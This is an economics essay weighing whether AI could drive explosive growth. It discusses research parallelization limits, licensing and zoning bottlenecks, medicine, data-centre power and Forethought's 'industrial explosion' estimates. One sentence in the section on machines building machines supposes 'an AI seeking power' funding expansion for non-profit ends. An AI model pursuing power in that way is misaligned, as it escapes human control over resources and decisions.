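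Benjamin Jones bases the value of 0.5 partly on his own work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about research tasks. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that fast.

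His ceilings vary by field. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. It might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, because experiments are a large part of the work. This weakens the second half of the explosive argument more than the first. The loop could keep accelerating in software research, but many of the inventions that would remove bottlenecks elsewhere, such as better medicines and materials, depend on laboratory experiments.

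Benjamin Jones also describes a double bottleneck. Slow tasks hold back progress within each field, and slow fields hold back the economy. A tenfold speed-up in software research does not give a tenfold speed-up in economic growth unless most other kinds of research accelerate too. His multiples apply only at first and would shrink as ideas became harder to find.

These ceilings assume a fixed set of automated tasks, so they don't refute Davidson and colleagues, who let the set grow. In both papers, the outcome depends much more on how many research tasks AI can take over than on how good it gets at a narrow set of them.

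### Research that has to happen in order

Even if AI could do every research task, a million AI researchers might not be a thousand times as useful as a thousand. A company that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that repeats the first team's discovery adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models understate how strong this limit could become. These models allow for some duplication but still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast.

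Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the rate at which a factory makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before building on it. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and treats them as a separate input to research. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to use it in parallel.

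How AI research would develop after full automation depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

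This weakens the evidence from past values of *r*. An *r* below 1 would still count against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. The past values come from a period when companies employed at most thousands of researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. That would be a thousandfold increase, and nobody has observed the effect of one that large in any field.

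AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore less than a hundred different people would. Trammell expects developers could eventually make the copies more varied. He also thinks automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to how confidently others forecast its date. To narrow the uncertainty, he suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed time.

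Ord reaches a related conclusion from the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If this time is fixed, output can't become infinite at a definite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Such a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. For example, if each generation of AI takes three months to build and is twice as efficient as its predecessor, six years of progress produce 24 generations and a 17-million-fold improvement, which is still finite.

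Large training runs can now take three months or more. Companies can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training could shorten it further, but some delay will always remain. The six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues is therefore best read as a forecast of very fast growth until the loop can't get any shorter. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, so an explosion is still possible despite the delay.

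### From ideas to growth

Even if AI produces many more ideas, economic growth might not follow. American companies spend far more on research than they used to, yet productivity growth has stayed roughly flat. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to falling research productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes that explanation, using 45 years of data on patenting by all American firms.

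They split the path from research to growth into two steps, from research spending to patents and from patents to growth. In the first step, they found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research input, and that extra research raises patenting at least as much as it used to. In the second, firms that increase their patenting still see their output per worker grow faster, and the link has stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the growth that remains after accounting for patents, which fell for firms on average.

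The cause could therefore lie outside any single firm's research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, suggests that ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that slower workforce growth may have reduced the number of new firms, and that large companies may use regulation and political connections to hold off competitors. Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations.

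Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because a company can file more of them for smaller inventions. The steady link between patents and growth makes this less worrying, but many important ideas are never patented.

If the finding is right, it supports both sides. Economic Innovation Group takes it as a warning that millions of AI geniuses might not produce a productivity boom, because the economy was not short of researchers. But it also implies that the returns to research have held up better than an *r* of 0.3 suggests, since that value rests on attributing to research a slowdown that may have other causes. A drag of one percentage point a year would hardly matter in an economy growing at 30%. Slow adoption would matter much more, because a firm that takes ten years to put a new idea to use will still take ten years if AI supplies a hundred ideas at once.

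## Sectors kept human by law or by preference

Part of the delay between a new idea and its use is deliberate. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies decide who may treat a patient, argue a case, put up a building or drive a taxi, and they wrote most of these rules when only a person could do the work. Customers also limit automation when they prefer a person to a machine that could do the job. If these limits cover enough of the economy and last long enough, they could slow growth however capable AI becomes.

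### How law slows automation

Licences reserve work for qualified people. For example, an August 2025 Illinois law bans AI from providing therapy and lets licensed therapists use it only for supporting work such as notes and scheduling.

Lawyers have similar protection. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that more than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose by default because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but one box asks about "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to confirm that this was legal. The judge agreed, but in 2025 an appeals court threw out the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong test. A chatbot could explain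 the form to everyone for almost nothing, but it is unclear whether that would be legal either.

Ownership rules can slow automation even when they don't regulate it directly. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and were paid for 1.6. Finding clients and managing the office took up much of the rest. A large company with central billing and marketing might charge $30 to $50 an hour instead of $260. But most states restrict who may share in legal fees, which keeps outside investors from building such a company.

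Construction depends on planning and building permits. In June 2025, California exempted most new housing inside its cities from environmental review, which opponents had used to delay projects in court. Zoning can matter more than the building work. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* imagined a large house that AI designs for $5,000 and a 3D printer builds for $25,000. The city-centre plot, where the law forbids flats, would still cost $750,000.

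The same driverless taxi can face very different rules in different cities. By August 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. That month, New York City gave the company its first permit to test there, which allowed up to eight cars, each with a trained person in the driver's seat.

Less visible pressures also slow automation. Fear of liability may keep doctors involved in a hospital's decisions even where no rule requires them, because a hospital that let software decide alone could not cite a doctor's judgment if a patient died. Public schools rarely lose pupils to cheaper rivals, so they have less reason to automate. Florida's constitution also caps class sizes, which ties the number of teachers to the number of children. Unions and professions also bargain directly over automation. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts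 ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030.

### How much of the economy this covers

The American figures below are for 2024 or the nearest available year. They come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services for health, the OECD for education, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis for the rest.

| Part of the economy | Share of GDP |
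|---|---|
| Health care | 18% |
| Government purchases, including public employees' pay | about 17% |
| Housing services (rent, including the rent owners notionally pay themselves) | about 12% |
| Education, public and private | about 6% |
| Building and improving homes | about 4% |

These categories overlap, because a public school counts as both education and government. Without the double counting they come to roughly half of GDP.

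Much less than half is work that law closes to machines. Housing services are mostly payment for the use of existing buildings, so they involve hardly any work to automate. Health spending includes drugs, equipment and a lot of paperwork, and government purchases include fighter jets. But the table leaves out law, trucking and banking, which also have restrictions. No official statistic measures the closed share, but 30% is a reasonable guess for a heavily regulated country, though probably a high one.

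### Medicine

The gap between what AI can do and what people let it do is clearest in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group of everyday emergency cases.

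| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier test of an OpenAI model by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The model matched and often outperformed doctors on a range of tasks, some involving real emergency patients.

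The law may not explain the whole gap. Microsoft compared its system with physicians working alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for cases this hard. The simulations also tested whether the diagnosis was right, but not whether patients would recover better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but has given no start date. Until someone runs such studies, cautious regulators and hospitals have reason to wait.

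Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the final stage of testing, of rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI had cut the time needed to develop a candidate drug from scratch to between 9 and 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said, as quoted in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

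The company's schedule puts approval in September 2030, four years after the first dose:

| Step | Planned end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks and analyse the results | December 2029 | 13 months |
| Prepare the application | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulator's review | September 2030 | 6 months |

Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so the whole path takes almost eleven years. If AI had found the candidate instantly, it would have saved 18 months, or about 14% of that time.

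The regulator's review takes only an eighth of the four years, while enrolment takes more than half. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, each enrolling one new patient every four months on average. More sites, or better software for finding patients, could shorten enrolment without a change in the law. The year of treatment is harder to shorten, because the drug is supposed to slow a disease that progresses over years. The law requires the trial, but much of its length depends on how fast the disease progresses and how much the company spends.

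The delay also does harm. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so at least half of those diagnosed when the trial began will probably die before its planned end, whether or not the drug works. Delays like this lead patients to campaign for faster approval.

### Thirty per cent closed

Suppose 30% of the economy is closed to automation and grows 1% a year, while the rest grows 20% a year. At σ = 0.5, the production function behind the ceiling calculation becomes

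*Y* = 1/(0.3/*H* + 0.7/*M*),

where *H* is the output of the closed part and *M* the output of the rest, each starting at 1. After ten years *H* is 1.10 and *M* is 6.19, so *Y* is 1/(0.272 + 0.113), or 2.6.

| Years | Closed part | Rest | Total output | Average growth over the previous decade | Closed part's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 30% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 10.0% | 71% |
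| 20 | 1.2 | 38 | 3.8 | 3.8% | 93% |
| 30 | 1.3 | 237 | 4.4 | 1.6% | 99% |

For the first decade, this economy grows as fast as China did in its best years. By the third decade, it grows more slowly than the United States does now, even though technology in the open part is improving as fast as ever. By then nearly all spending goes to the closed part, an extreme Baumol effect, so further progress in the open part adds little to overall growth.

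The result depends on the size of the closed part and on σ. The next table gives total output after twenty years as a multiple of its starting level.

| Closed share at the start | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 9.5 | 27 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6.8 |

The example also assumes that nobody who loses a job in the open part takes one in the closed part. If everyone did, and the closed part's output rose in proportion to its workforce, total output after twenty years would be about 11 times its starting level instead of 3.8. How much a rule slows growth therefore depends on what it restricts. A country where only people may teach can still triple its number of teachers, but a cap on the number of doctors in training restricts people as well as machines, so it slows growth much more.

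A decade of explosive growth, at 30% a year, would raise output 13.8-fold. If σ is 0.5, workers move freely and machine output in the open part is unlimited, output can rise at most by a factor of 1 divided by the square of the closed share. That limit is 16-fold at a closed share of 25% and 11-fold at 30%, so a share above about 27% would prevent a decade of such growth. In the written debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth only if AI cannot automate roughly a quarter of tasks or more, which is close to this threshold. Besiroglu thought so large a remainder implausible, but that is a judgement about what machines will be able to do, and a law can close tasks that machines do well.

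### How firm the rules are

A rule costs more to keep as the rest of the economy improves. If the closed part grew 20% a year like everything else, output would reach 6.2 times its starting level after ten years and 38 times after twenty. Keeping it closed therefore costs about 5% of potential output in the first year, 58% after ten years and 90% after twenty. People would notice the rising price of the closed part's product, which after ten years would be 5.5 times as high relative to the average price of everything, while incomes would have risen only 2.6-fold.

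California's housing exemption shows that some legislators already respond to such costs. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for chronic illnesses without a doctor approving each one. Licensing used to reserve such tasks for people, though renewals are about the easiest of them to hand to an AI.

But rising prices also give the people inside a closed sector more to defend, and more money to defend it with. LegalZoom, which helps customers fill in legal documents online, has faced suits over unlicensed legal practice since at least 2011. Customers sued in Missouri, the state bar acted in North Carolina, trademark lawyers sued in California, and in 2024 a customer brought a class action in New Jersey. Curl and colleagues report that the company paid compensation and changed how it worked. It stayed in business, so the suits slowed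 the automation of a fairly routine service for more than a decade without stopping it. Less encouragingly, many American cities kept tight limits on new flats for decades while rents climbed.

Competition between countries is likely to weaken rules on goods and services that people can get from abroad. A patient can consult an AI system run from another country or fly to one that has approved a treatment. Governments may also be reluctant to fall behind a rival that automates more freely. Houses, schools and nursing homes are harder to import, and voters may accept lower incomes for a long time if they think the rules protect them.

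Work can also move into the home, because licensing restricts who may sell advice much more effectively than it restricts what people ask a chatbot. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology described a man who had a chatbot draft a legal document and then paid a lawyer only to check it, for a fraction of the usual fee. The newsletter's writers replied that simple jobs such as wills will probably get cheaper. GDP would understate the gain, because a consultation that used to cost $300 drops out of the statistics when the customer does the work at home for free.

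Even full freedom to use AI might not make court cases cheaper, because each side needs better lawyers than the other. If AI lets both sides write ten times as many motions, both may have to do so to keep up. Curl and colleagues compare this with the arrival of digital documents, which made searching easier but also gave each side far more material to demand from the other. Among America's largest companies, average yearly litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on the cause. They also point out that human judges would still have to read whatever the machines wrote. That limit would remain even if licensing rules were repealed, unless machines were allowed to judge cases.

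### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Legal limits are one part of a broader argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the paper on legal services. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. They expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the product built with it, and the product from its adoption. Narayanan's slides of the same name, for a World Bank audience, use programming as the example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to write simple apps, and only later do people reorganise their work around it. Each stage has its own delays, and a model's high score on a test is weak evidence that the product is useful. The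 magazine Prospect summarises one of the paper's cases, hospital software that predicts conditions such as sepsis, which often failed when staff used it on real patients.

*Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024) adds older examples of slow adoption. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt first used tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another twenty years to become common in the Corn Belt. Telephone companies took almost a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. Rinehart concludes that explosive growth would require AI to spread without any friction, with not even data centres having to wait for permits.

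That goes too far, since growth can be explosive for a decade even with some friction. But a lag like the tractor's would be enough to prevent explosive growth, because the 72-fold rise in output from automating 95% of tasks is explosive only if it takes less than about 16 years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. It denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. This logic is correct, but it does not count against the forecast of slow early growth.

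Besiroglu's objection bears more directly on speed. Earlier machines often required many expensive changes at once, as when factories had to rearrange their floors to gain much from electric motors. AI that can do whatever a person does would need fewer, because it could take over a job as a new employee does, with the same email account and forms. Besiroglu also points to China, South Korea and other Asian economies that grew by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. They adopted new methods across their whole economies within a generation or two, so institutions can change faster than the example of the tractor suggests. But they were copying methods that already worked elsewhere, and they still grew at only about a third of the explosive rate.

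Besiroglu also expects investors to focus on automating whichever task is holding back the rest. Clancy agrees, but notes that the incentive to do this has grown with wages for a century without any visible rise in growth.

Programming is the best test so far, because no licence protects it and AI tools reached it early. Adoption took a few years, which counts against the view that it takes decades. But the gains were smaller in finished releases than in code, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Adoption would be slower in a regulated field.

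The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor's case about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their case about misuse rests on society's ability to build up defences. The distinction is sensible, because criminals don't need a permit or an organisation's approval to use AI.

### When customers want a person

Understanding AI makes its strongest case for human service with childcare. Children need affection to develop well, so a parent can reject a competent robot without being prejudiced. The other example is coffee, which machines already make excellently, yet many customers pay for a person to operate the machine.

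The coffee example is more convincing than an opinion because it is real market behaviour, but the customer is also paying for a table and somewhere to meet friends, and the price gap is only a few dollars. Chess is clearer evidence, since spectators still follow human tournaments even though computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. In supermarkets, however, shoppers have largely accepted self-checkout, and few seem to miss the cashier enough to pay for one. People in the Harvard survey resisted automating clergy and childcare workers, but they were not asked how much more they would pay for a human, which is the figure a growth model requires. A customer who gladly pays an extra dollar for a barista may not pay an extra thirty, in which case demand behaves like the demand for Baumol's stately houses.

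Work that customers want a person to do seems unlikely to exceed 10% of American GDP. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures, hotels and restaurants produce about 3% of GDP, arts, entertainment and recreation about 1%, and "other services", which range from hairdressers and churches to car repair, about 2%. Machines could do some of this work without anyone objecting, while childcare, teaching and nursing would add to the total.

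With 10% of the economy closed and σ at 0.5, output could rise tenfold even if nobody changed jobs, and a hundredfold if everyone moved to the remaining work. Workers could also move into these jobs more easily than into medicine. A former accountant can learn to run a café or coach a football team in months, and training places aren't capped as they are in medical schools. So if these sectors stay at their current size, preference alone would probably not prevent a decade of explosive growth.

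Demand for services provided by humans could become much larger as people get richer. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that if only humans can supply human connection, it will become relatively more expensive, provided that humans remain in control. Families who can afford any number of machine-made goods may spend most of their income on teachers, carers and performers. Total output would then grow slowly as long as an hour of human company still took an hour of someone's time to provide. But buyers would have chosen these services over cheaper machine ones, so slow growth would be a poor measure of how well off they were. It would also be a poor guide to how fast machines could build more machines, since robot factories would not need these services.

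## What it takes for machines to build more machines

Robot factories need ore, chips, electricity, buildings, and people or machines to do repairs. A slow sector therefore limits the growth of machines, as opposed to the growth of GDP, only if it supplies something needed to make more machines. Haircuts aren't needed for that, and neither is schooling, at least until machine production runs short of trained engineers.

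In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures, mining, manufacturing, construction, utilities and transport together produce about a fifth of American GDP. Suppose these industries doubled their output every year for ten years, while the rest of the economy stood still and nobody changed jobs. They would end up producing 1,024 times as much. At σ = 0.5, total output would be

1/(0.2/1,024 + 0.8) = 1.25

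times its starting level. Someone who watched only GDP would see growth of about 2.3% a year and conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

Private investors would stop funding this expansion long before it reached a thousandfold. In the same example, goods become so plentiful relative to services that the machine-making industries' share of spending falls from 20% to about 0.02%, and their revenue drops by more than 99%. The expansion could continue only if someone, such as a government in an arms race or an AI seeking power, wanted the machines for a purpose other than profit.

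### Work that growth cannot do without

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) makes a similar distinction for the whole economy. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows forever. All other work is supplementary. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, and feeding and sheltering people. Supplementary work may include hospitality, design and customer support.

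In the model, people or computers can do any task, and it takes a certain amount of computing to replace an hour of human work. Restrepo assumes that this amount is finite for every task and that total computing, *Q*, grows without limit. The economy then eventually automates every bottleneck, and output approaches

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + human work, measured by the computing it saves),

plus a limited amount from supplementary work that people keep. *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Human work is now only an addition to computing, so output grows as fast as *Q* does and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If AI also does the science, growth is faster by a factor of 1 + *r*, where *r* is again the return to research effort. With the earlier value of 0.3 for general technology, 30% growth in computing gives 39% growth in output.

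Whether work is supplementary depends on what people want. In the constant-elasticity formula, every task is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. If the number of haircuts stays fixed while other production keeps growing, either the shortage caps total output (σ below 1) or the price of a haircut rises forever (σ of 1 or more). Haircuts are supplementary only if people eventually stop bidding up their price. The production-loop test doesn't depend on what people want, because a steelworks needs ore and power whatever people will pay for a haircut.

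*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that machines can do everything. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary however much computing there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would still be needed to verify the machines' work. This seems more convincing for legal advice than for the production loop, where it is obvious when a robot can't lift a pallet, although a hidden flaw in a chip or a weld is harder to find.

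Restrepo takes the growth of computing (*Q*) as given. In the model, *Q* can also include the energy that machines need for physical work. How fast *Q* could grow in practice depends on the production loop, in which machines build more machines.

### Workers, neighbours and investors

As long as people work in the loop, it depends on their housing and health care, and a shortage of homes near a chip factory can delay the factory. But the people who already work in these industries have homes and doctors. The loop needs more housing and health care only if it needs more workers, and automation lets output grow faster than the workforce.

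Public opposition to data centres is a bigger obstacle. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. This opposition restricts something the loop needs, unlike a preference for human baristas. However, local votes can push construction to another county or country, and they would have less effect on a project that a national government considered vital.

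For now, investors are willing to pay. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts American investment in AI data centres and their equipment at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its previous share. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers.

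Funding could become a bottleneck within a few years. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Five doublings would bring annual spending to $32 trillion, roughly equal to total world investment today. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but spending on this scale would still require either enormous revenue or a government willing to fund it without expecting revenue.

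### How fast each link grows now

New mines take the longest to open. S&P Global, a data company, found that mines that began producing between 2020 and 2023 did so almost 18 years after discovery, on average. World steel output has stayed near 1.9 billion tonnes a year since 2020. Slow mine openings and flat steel output need not limit robot production soon, because existing supplies are so large. A billion humanoid robots at 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes in total, about 3% of a year's steel output. Scarcer materials would run short earlier. If each robot needed a kilogram of rare-earth magnets for its motors, a billion robots would use several years of world magnet production at recent rates.

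Chip output is growing fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more AI processors than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some also comes from switching existing production lines to AI products, which can't continue once all the lines have switched.

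Epoch AI found that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than by production of the processor itself. New factories take years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Every such plant also depends on skills that are hard to write down and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

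The electricity supply is growing much more slowly. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on work by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and identifies power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, however, lists advanced chips alongside gas turbines and transformers among the supplies that have tightened over the past year. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory.

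Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025. Yet turbine manufacturers plan only modest expansions of existing factories, presumably because they fear having too much capacity if the boom ends. If so, the five-year wait partly reflects doubts about future demand, and a buyer who guaranteed orders for twenty years could shorten it.

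Construction can be quick where power is available. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss developers' timelines of one to two years.

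The table shows how long several links would take to double at recent rates. The robot figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The American electricity figures come from the insurance broker Howden, which Arshad cites, and the Chinese figure comes from China's National Energy Administration.

| Part of the loop | Recent growth per year | Years to double |
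|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 150% | 0.75 |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 130% | 0.8 |
| Power to American data centres, average since 2000 | 19% | 4 |
| Chinese generating capacity (2024) | 15% | 5 |
| Industrial robots in use (2025) | 9% | 8 |
| American grid capacity, average since 2000 | 2% | 35 |
| World steel output since 2020 | about 0% | none in sight |

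Fast-growing sectors expand by taking a larger share of what slow-growing sectors produce. Data centres took about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025. If their demand doubled every year while the grid barely grew, they would need 80% of it after four years. Howden calculates that, at current growth rates, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources to keep their share at 5% through 2030. The firm considers this unlikely. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction.

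The Chinese figure shows that 2% a year is not a physical limit. American demand for power hardly grew for about 25 years, and utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", the consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune. But even China's growth rate is far below that of AI chips.

Maintenance has no comparable growth rate, but training times give a rough idea of how long it takes to add capacity. An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. Fast growth postpones some of the work. If the number of machines doubles every year, half of them are less than a year old and few have worn out. But cleaning, inspecting and fixing faults in new equipment can't wait, and the old power stations and refineries that supply the loop would need as much maintenance as before.

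### The industrial explosion

In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine what would happen if AI closed the loop of machines building more machines. They expect physical production to accelerate later than software, because robots are harder to train than programs and factories take longer to copy.

At the start, people would still do the physical work under AI direction. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI system watched, gave advice and coordinated the whole site. Forethought estimates that individual workers could become twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold.

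That looks too high for a gain without many more machines. The threefold factor comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, but the best firms probably also have better workers and newer equipment, so the factors overlap. Even if they didn't, twice as many workers at twice the speed would crowd around the same number of machines. Suppose better organisation triples what workers and machines produce together, while the other two factors quadruple labour alone. With labour earning two-thirds of income and σ at 0.5, output rises by

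3 × 1/(0.67/4 + 0.33) = 6,

or about sixfold. That would still be an enormous change, and it needs no progress in robotics at all.

Next, robots would replace the workers, so growth would no longer depend on the number of people. The factories would together have to make every machine they use, but no single robot would have to copy itself. Growth would also speed up as robots became cheaper. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to go through one to five doublings before its growth rate doubles.

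If the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years, which is another finite-time singularity. Forethought expects physical limits to stop the acceleration when machines double in days or weeks. By then the loop would use nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. The note compares these machines with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. Flies show that small, complex things can reproduce quickly, but they can't build power stations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could copy itself.

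### Checking the one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate, using two methods, that the robot population would at first double in about a year if unlimited AI directed today's physical technology.

Forethought's first method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value added from $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If factories put everything they produced into more factories, they would replace their own value in 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less. The note contains two mistakes that don't affect its answers. It gives the dollar figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since American GDP was about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing was about a tenth of it. It also prints the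 formulas for both of its methods upside down, with earnings divided by cost.

The assumption that factories reinvest everything matters most. Economies today invest only about a fifth of their output.

| Share of output reinvested | Current productivity | Twice as productive | Four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4.2 years | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 10.4 years | 5.2 | 2.6 |

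The method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and power companies use far more capital per dollar of output than manufacturers do. It counts plants that make breakfast cereal as if they could make machine tools. It also ignores human labour, which is roughly half the cost of new capital, but Forethought expects factories that run day and night to make up for this.

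The other method compares the value of a robot's work with the robot's price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock (three times the hours) at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes a factory that already exists and spreads its construction cost over about ten years. If robots are to double in *T* years, new factories must pay for themselves in *T* years too, so that part of the cost rises by a factor of 10/*T*. Let *k* be the factory's share of the robot's price. In thousands of dollars, the robot breaks even when

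240 × *T* = 100 × (1 − *k* + 10*k*/*T*).

The solution is 0.9 years if *k* is 10%, 1.3 years if it is 30%, and 2.0 years if the factory accounts for the whole price. This agrees with Forethought's adjusted range of one to two years. If AI replaces the human thinking that goes into making robots, the note's estimate falls to about a year or less.

This result depends on how good the robot is. If it worked at half an average person's pace, it would earn $60,000 a year even if it never stopped, and at a *k* of 30% it would take 2.9 years to break even. The calculation also values robot labour at today's human wage, which would fall once there were hundreds of millions of robots. Robots would also become cheaper to make, but the price of ore or electricity might not fall.

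Energy also limits how fast machines can build more machines. A 2015 review by Bhandari and colleagues found that solar panels took between about one and four years to generate the energy used to make them. A loop that ran on solar power and put all of it into making more panels would need at least eight months to double at the low end and nearly three years at the high end. Doubling would take longer if the loop made anything else, and less time with newer panels, which take less energy to produce.

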